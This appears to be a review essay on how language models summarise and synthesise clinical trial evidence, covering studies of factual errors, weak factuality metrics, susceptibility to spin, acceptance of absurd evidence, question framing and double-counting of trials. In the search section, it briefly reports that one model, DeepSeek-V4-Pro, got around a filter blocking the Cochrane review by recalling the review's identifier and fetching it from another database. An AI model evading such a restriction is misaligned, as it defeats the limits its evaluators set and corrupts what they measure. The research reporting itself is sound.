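A plain-language summary often has to include things that aren't in the source, such as an explanation of whiplash. A strict test of faithfulness would count that as an error even when the explanation is correct and useful. In *FACTPICO*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024), including Wallace, therefore judged additions separately. They had three models simplify 115 abstracts from Evidence Inference 2.0, which gave 345 summaries. Two fifth-year medical students rated the summaries, and both rated 75 of them. The students scored each of the four PICO elements and the trial's findings from 1 (missing) to 4 (accurate). They also marked any added information and judged whether it was correct.

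| Model | Population | Intervention | Comparator | Outcome | Findings | Summaries with a false addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3.30 | 3.70 | 3.42 | 3.77 | 3.46 | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 3.12 | 3.52 | 3.20 | 3.56 | 3.25 | 31% |
| Llama-2 | 2.71 | 3.40 | 2.70 | 3.41 | 2.80 | 38% |

Alpaca, a small open model, came first on every measure because it hardly simplified the abstracts. It mostly deleted parts of them and kept the rest, and its summaries were slightly harder to read than the originals by a standard readability formula. GPT-4 lowered the reading level by almost three school grades, but 36 of its 115 summaries contained at least one false addition. Where both students had rated a summary, it was counted if either of them marked a false addition.

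The false additions vary a lot in how much harm they could do. GPT-4 ended one summary by recommending morphine injections for "granny or grandpa", which the student called bad advice even though the facts were technically right. Llama-2 presented the aim of a study as its result. The researchers set out to test whether raloxifene protects the bones of diabetes-prone rats, but the summary described it as a medicine that can help prevent diabetes from weakening bones.

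Omissions could be just as misleading. One trial compared general advice on healthy eating with several levels of personal advice, one of which used a genetic test. GPT-4 described it as a study of whether people who know they carry a risk gene eat better. It left out the general advice, so a reader can't tell what "no difference" means.

Joseph and colleagues also scored the summaries automatically and compared the results with the students' average ratings. The best of the older factuality metrics reached a rank correlation of 0.41. GPT-4 as a judge reached 0.62, or 0.63 when it first extracted the PICO elements and findings and then compared them. Three smaller language models were close to useless, at 0.12 or below. Even the higher correlations may overstate how well the metrics judge factuality. Alpaca's summaries were both the most accurate and the closest to the source wording, so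 a metric could achieve part of its correlation just by giving copied text high scores. The researchers also excluded the added explanations, because checking them requires outside knowledge, so the results don't show whether a metric would catch the raloxifene claim.

Later ratings of plain-language summaries are more favourable, but they measure something different. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025), assessors judged summaries of 18 reviews without knowing who had written each one. They would have submitted GPT-4o's version in 64% of cases and the published human version in 36%. They scored information, readability, detail and compliance with Cochrane's guidelines, but nobody compared each statement with the review, so a false but fluent addition could have passed.

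### Do factuality metrics measure factuality?

In May 2026, Wallace spoke about evaluation to a US National Academies committee that is updating the standards for systematic reviews, at the webinar *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026). In his slides, *Evaluating AI systems*, he called factuality "slippery" and warned that tests that seem reasonable can be brittle. Some of his evidence came from *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024), a study presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, in which he and Ramprasad tried to make six metrics fail.

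All six metrics measure faithfulness, because they compare a summary with its source. Findings-JSD and Delta-EI instead compare the summary with a reference conclusion. One of the six generates questions and checks whether the two texts yield the same answers. Another estimates whether the source implies the summary's sentences. Three are models trained to judge such pairs of texts, and the last prompts GPT-4o-mini for a score. The test texts were mostly news and conversations, with some clinical material.

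Ramprasad and Wallace trained a simple classifier to predict human judgements of faithfulness from surface features such as word overlap. They called an example easy if the classifier was confidently right about it and hard if it was confidently wrong. Every metric did best on the easy examples and much worse on the hard ones. This would be expected if the metrics rely on the same surface features. However, the method exaggerates the drop somewhat, because examples that annotators had mislabelled would also tend to land in the hard group.

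In a more direct test, the researchers took summaries with known errors and compared two kinds of edit. Corrections by people should raise a metric's score, while harmless rewordings by GPT-4 should not change it. The question-answering metric's score barely changed after corrections. Four other metrics gave a higher score when the researchers left the error in place and added a random sentence from the source, and the gain was often as large as for a real correction. Only GPT-4o-mini reliably distinguished corrections from harmless edits.

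Adding even an empty phrase, "the document discusses", to the end of a summary raised the scores of several metrics by 0.1 to 0.15 on a 0-to-1 scale, about as much as correcting its errors. In an extreme case the researchers picked out, the score of a claim that water has a "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49. A developer who tuned a summarizer to such a metric could move up a ranking without making the summaries more accurate. GPT-4o-mini was hardly affected.

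GPT-4o-mini had a different weakness when judging summaries. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles that other researchers had altered to support a false claim. A faithful summary of such an article repeats the false claim, so one that states the true fact instead is unfaithful. GPT-4o-mini scored the true but unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases, whereas with unaltered articles it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2%. The gap between its scores for supported and unsupported summaries was also narrower with the altered articles. Ramprasad and Wallace conclude that GPT models "often" fall back on prior knowledge, which is too strong for a 3% reversal rate. But when a trial overturns an accepted treatment, an unfaithful summary that repeats the old belief could get a good score for the same reason.

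In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) got much better results from automatic judges by asking them a narrower question. For each of 30 hospital patients at Stanford, doctors chose three key facts that a discharge summary must contain, such as a new diagnosis or a change of medication. Ten language models then voted on whether a generated summary included each fact. Their majority verdict agreed with that of seven physicians with a kappa of 0.81 for one summarizer and 0.75 for another. On the first summarizer's output, a single physician agreed with the other six with an average kappa of 0.67.

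This doesn't contradict Ramprasad and Wallace as much as it seems to. The jury only had to look for facts that a doctor had already singled out, and a summary could include all three key facts and still contain a made-up claim elsewhere. The jury also looked for contradictions of the key facts, but the researchers report no kappa for this. Trial evidence also differs from discharge summaries because, to write the key facts for a set of conflicting trials, a doctor would first have to work out what the trials show together.

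## How later models handle conflicting, spun and false evidence

Working out what conflicting trials show together is partly arithmetic. Suppose one trial estimates a drug's effect at 0.40 with a standard error of 0.20, and a much larger one estimates it at 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. The standard error measures how far chance is likely to push an estimate off, and an effect about twice as large as its standard error counts as statistically significant. The first trial is therefore just significant on its own. With the usual meta-analysis weights (the variance is the squared standard error), the first trial gets 1/0.04 = 25 and the second 1/0.0025 = 400. The pooled effect is

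(25 × 0.40 + 400 × 0.05) / 425 ≈ 0.07,

with a standard error of 1/√425 ≈ 0.05. That is not significant, so the two trials together don't establish that the drug works. A summarizer that treated them as equals would arrive at 0.225, and one that repeated the more striking abstract would report a clear benefit.

### Reordering and removing trials

The order of the trials doesn't change the sum, so it should not change a summary either. Removing a trial should change the summary if it changes the pooled result. Without the large trial, the effect in the example is 0.40 and significant. In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2023), DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, including Wallace and Marshall, tested both changes on GPT-4 and about a dozen smaller summarizers.

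The researchers used Cochrane reviews that contain a meta-analysis. A classifier from RobotReviewer inferred whether each summary reported a significant effect, and they compared its answer with the pooled result. GPT-3 had disagreed with Cochrane authors more often than not, but GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.628 on this test, higher than the human authors' conclusions at 0.577. The smaller models scored between 0.414 and 0.568.

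GPT-4 did worse when the researchers changed the inputs. Shuffling the trials sometimes flipped its conclusions between "significant" and "not significant", though less often than for most other models. The researchers also took 139 reviews with conflicting evidence and removed enough trials to reverse the pooled result. On these, GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.511 and an accuracy of 53%, little better than chance. Some of the drop may come from the choice of reviews, since those with conflicting trials are probably harder to begin with.

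The main objection to all these figures is that the classifier is a poor measure. Its labels for the human conclusions matched the pooled results only 68.6% of the time. About 31% of the pooled results were significant, so a program that always answered "no significant effect" would have done about as well. In one mismatch, the pooled result for ibuprofen in children with migraine was significant, and the Cochrane authors wrote that low-quality evidence shows ibuprofen "appears to improve pain freedom". The classifier labelled this as no significant difference, apparently because of the cautious wording. GPT-4 tends to open with a blunt statement about whether the treatment works, which is easier to classify, so its lead over the human authors may be due to style. The human conclusions had higher plain accuracy, at 68.6% against 64.0% for GPT-4.

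The same study has a more reliable result from models' summaries of critics' film reviews, where a program can measure the tone of a summary fairly well. The tone of GPT-4's summaries correlated with the films' actual ratings at 0.90, compared with 0.84 for summaries by people. After the researchers deleted some of the positive or negative reviews, GPT-4's summaries still followed the balance of opinion in the remaining reviews, but more loosely, with a correlation of 0.68.

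DeYoung and colleagues proposed a remedy that requires no retraining. The model writes five varied candidate summaries. RobotReviewer labels the finding of each input trial, and the majority label becomes the expected finding. The program picks the most probable candidate that reports this finding, or abstains if none does. GPT-4 abstained on 45% of the reviews, and its F1 on the rest rose only to 0.653. A much smaller model, Flan-T5-Base, gained more (from 0.538 to 0.660) and abstained on 36%.

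A majority vote is also a crude substitute for pooling, because it misses effects that small trials show only when combined. But even when the researchers replaced the vote with the true pooled finding, GPT-4 abstained on 41% of the reviews. In those cases, according to the classifier, none of its five attempts contained the right conclusion, so choosing better among them could not have helped.

Evidence from newer models points the same way. Polzak and colleagues, whose best model, DeepSeek V3, chose the Cochrane answer about 62% of the time, found that accuracy fell as fewer of the trials agreed with the review. But their measure of agreement is partly circular. They measured it by having DeepSeek V3 answer each question from one trial at a time, and questions that a language model can answer from any single trial are bound to be easy for language models. Accuracy also fell as the certainty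 of the evidence fell, and this finding isn't circular because the Cochrane authors graded the certainty themselves.

### Spin

Even a model that weighs trials properly can mislead readers if it faithfully repeats the spin in trial reports. In a trial of 400 women with advanced breast cancer, the time before the disease progressed did not differ significantly between treatment A and comparator B (hazard ratio 0.92, p = 0.43). The abstract spun this result by concluding that treatment A was "at least as effective" and that the results slightly favoured it.

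In *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025), Yun, Zhang and colleagues, again including Wallace and Marshall, tested 22 models on 30 such abstracts from cancer trials, all with non-significant main results. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and several biomedical models. For a 2014 experiment on doctors and cancer researchers, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues had written a version of each abstract without spin and replaced the treatment names with neutral labels. Yun and colleagues asked the models to rate, as those experts had, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10.

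The experts rated the treatments 0.71 points higher when the abstract contained spin. The models rated them 3.38 points higher on average, and all 22 showed a larger gap than the experts. Models may use more of the scale than people do, which would exaggerate the difference between the two groups. The paired abstracts also differ in more than tone. The neutral version of the breast cancer abstract adds the death rates, which were slightly higher with treatment A (35.4% against 33.5%). Readers couldn't work out those rates from the original, but this was as true of the experts as of the models.

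Many of the models could detect spin when asked. Average accuracy was 0.67, compared with 0.50 for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.97. But even the models that scored above 0.80 were influenced by spin more than the experts were when rating the treatment.

The spin carried over into plain-language summaries. All 22 models rewrote both versions of each abstract for a fifth grader, and three models then rated the treatment from the summaries alone. Summaries of spun abstracts got higher ratings, by 2.47 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the rater, 3.59 with GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 with OpenBioLLM 70B. These figures don't show how far a patient would be misled, because the raters are themselves susceptible to spin and no lay readers took part. They also can't show whether the models made the spin worse.

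Prompting considerably reduced the effect of spin. When the prompt correctly stated whether the abstract contained spin, the average gap fell from 3.38 to 1.94. When it gave the model's own verdict instead, the gap fell to 2.59. Asking the model to check for spin and rate the treatment in the same prompt reduced the gap most, to 1.14. For a study of a cervical screening method, this combined prompt lowered GPT-4o Mini's rating of the spun abstract from 7 to 4 and its rating of the neutral one from 3 to 2.

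The improvement was smaller on 150 further abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. GPT-4o had written the neutral versions of these abstracts and probably removed the spin less thoroughly, and the gap started at only 1.99. Correct labels reduced it to 1.05, but the models' own labels made no difference (2.00), and the combined prompt helped less than it had on the cancer trials.

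*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026), a study from outside Wallace's group, tests whether small open models can detect outcome switching. In this kind of spin, a trial sets out to measure one outcome and then reports another that turned out better. The models judged whether pairs of planned and reported outcomes matched. "Pain", for example, does not match "pain severity and knee range of motion". A vote among OLMo, Mistral and BioMistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.90 on 2,496 pairs. Always answering "different" would have given an accuracy of 0.79. Older BERT models trained for the task had F1 scores between 0.87 and 0.90, though on data that still contained duplicates. The newer models can also explain their answers. The researchers judged more than half of the explanations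 valuable, but about one in ten contained made-up content. The method requires outcomes that someone has already extracted, and it can't detect the kind of wording in the breast cancer abstract.

### Evidence that cannot be true

Spin exaggerates a real result, whereas Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) gave models plainly false evidence in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*. Wallace and Chantal Shaib, who led the GPT-3 study, are co-authors. The researchers took 203 questions from the dataset of Polzak and colleagues, each with its trial reports, and replaced the treatment throughout with one of four things: a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas or heroin. They left the reported results unchanged, so a model might be given a report that patients did better on heroin than on a placebo.

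Without the reports, the nine models often answered "uncertain" to the altered questions. With the reports, they answered much as they had for the real treatments. The models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, small and very large versions of Llama 3.1, and HuatuoGPT-o1, which has extra medical training. Neither size nor medical training made a consistent difference. A prompt that encouraged skepticism helped a little, but even then, swapping in a false treatment raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model.

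The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned the problem either. For the dangerous substances, up to 80% of the outputs showed no sign of doubt. Some outputs included explanations for the absurdity, such as that a SIM card might be a flat, absorbable material. One included an objection that cocaine has no place in HIV treatment, along with doubts about the article's reliability.

Whether this counts as failure depends on the question. The models were asked what the studies showed, and they reported it. Accepting a made-up word is reasonable because it looks just like the name of a new drug, and a model that rejected every surprising result would be useless when a trial overturns accepted practice. Mo and colleagues accept that faithfulness to the input is usually desirable. But for mustard gas, a good answer would report the stated result and add that the report can't be right. Most of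 the models left out that warning, both in multiple choice and in free-form answers, which have more room for it.

To study how one model, Qwen2.5-7B, represented the word "toaster", the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell everyday objects from real treatments using the model's internal representations of words. After about six mentions in the altered reports, the classifier labeled "toaster" as a treatment. Inserting the word into random sentences from trial reports did not have this effect. The test covered only one word in one small model, but it suggests that the model starts with the ordinary meaning and loses it as the false evidence accumulates.

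The researchers tried two further remedies on two small models, with little effect. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged implausible evidence in advance. In the other, each small model first answered from memory and then received its own answer along with the reports. With both remedies, the models' reasoning contained more doubts about the evidence, but their final answers still mostly followed it.

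### The wording of the question

The wording of a patient's question can also affect a model's answer when the evidence stays the same. In *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, with Wallace as last author, compiled 6,614 pairs of questions such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" Eight models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3, answered both questions in each pair from the same trial abstracts. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each answer by whether it reported the outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain.

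The two answers agreed in 72.0% of cases, compared with a baseline of 76.2% when the models received the positive question twice. Framing therefore accounts for about four percentage points of disagreement, and the other 24 occur even when the wording stays the same. Some of this disagreement may come from the classifier's own inconsistency. Answers can also disagree without contradicting each other, since "the same" and "uncertain" count as different answers.

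The effect was larger in four-turn conversations, in which the user grew increasingly committed to taking or avoiding the treatment. Agreement was 78.4% at baseline and 70.7% with opposite framings. The gap generally widened as the conversation went on, except with GPT-5.1. Some pairs ask for different things, since the studies that show benefit are not the ones that show harm, and this could explain some of the disagreement. But that explanation doesn't apply to the simple effectiveness question, where the effect was strongest.

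The framing effect was about the same for everyday wording ("womb cancer") as for technical wording ("uterine carcinosarcoma"), although Yun and colleagues had expected everyday wording to increase it. All of these figures measure consistency. A model could score perfectly by giving the same wrong answer twice, because the researchers did not compare the answers with the Cochrane conclusions.

### Searching, selecting and counting

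In most of these tests, the researchers gave the model the evidence. Jung and colleagues, who are not part of Wallace's group, had systems search for it themselves. Their results can be used to compare searching with answering from memory. The table gives F1 for agreement with the Cochrane review on 268 questions. All the reviews were published after the models' training data ended.

| Model | From memory | With web search | With web search, Cochrane review filtered out |
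|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

When the models couldn't retrieve the review itself, none of the three gained much from searching, and two did worse than from memory. This is partly because the scoring counts a true statement from a trial against the system if the review doesn't mention it, and systems that search tend to find more such details. Still, if the models could combine the trials they found, the last column should be clearly higher than the first. The best system in the main test, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, dropped from 0.508 to 0.337 when the filter was on, so much of its apparent skill at synthesis came from finding the finished review. The filter needed constant repair. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around it by recalling a review's identifier and requesting the article from another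 database.

The public products that Jung and colleagues tested had no filter, and they did not do well either. Google's AI Overview scored 0.384 and OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, scored 0.522. AI Overview contradicted the review at least once in 56% of its answers, and OpenEvidence did so in 51%. Longer answers have more chances to include a contradiction, so these rates do not mean that half the answers reached the wrong overall conclusion.

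Systems can also err by leaving out relevant studies before they weigh any evidence. *MetaSyn* (2026) tested agents on 422 published meta-analyses and a collection of about 140,000 articles. The best search put 91.7% of the relevant studies among its first 200 results, but no agent included more than 51.2% of the relevant studies. Some decisions about which studies to include require the full text of the articles, which the agents did not have.

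The opposite error is to count a study more than once. Trials often produce several papers, such as a main report and later analyses of the same patients. In the pooling example, if the small trial had two follow-up papers and a reviewer entered each as a new trial with the same result, the pooled effect would rise from 0.07 to 0.11 and become significant. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make this mistake. One of its cases has three papers on erenumab, a drug that prevents migraine: the main report of the STRIVE trial, a later analysis of STRIVE, and a report of a separate trial, ARISE.

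When asked which of the two later papers came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 chose ARISE all ten times. But in five separate runs, when given the main report and the later STRIVE analysis and asked to judge the evidence as a whole, it marked the later analysis as independent support every time. The same happened with two other drugs. GPT-5.5 did not make this mistake with exact copies of a paper, so the error seems specific to papers that look new.

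A simple instruction to group papers by trial corrected GPT-5.5's error. In two further cases, the error fell from four runs in five to none, and the model still credited the independent trial every time. Ministral-3-8B also improved in one case, but Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B did not. GPT-5.5 also did well on related tasks: it disregarded results from the wrong kind of patient and recognised results that went against the claim. The study covered only 14 clinical topics, and it measured whether the model labelled a paper as independent, which may not always affect the final conclusion.

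Xie and colleagues' system records which study, comparison, population, outcome and time point each number belongs to, from extraction to the finished meta-analysis. It recovered most trial results correctly and reached 80.2% agreement on judgements about how certain the evidence is. Each judgement covered one aspect of certainty. A review's overall grade combines several of these judgements, so it could be wrong more than one time in five.
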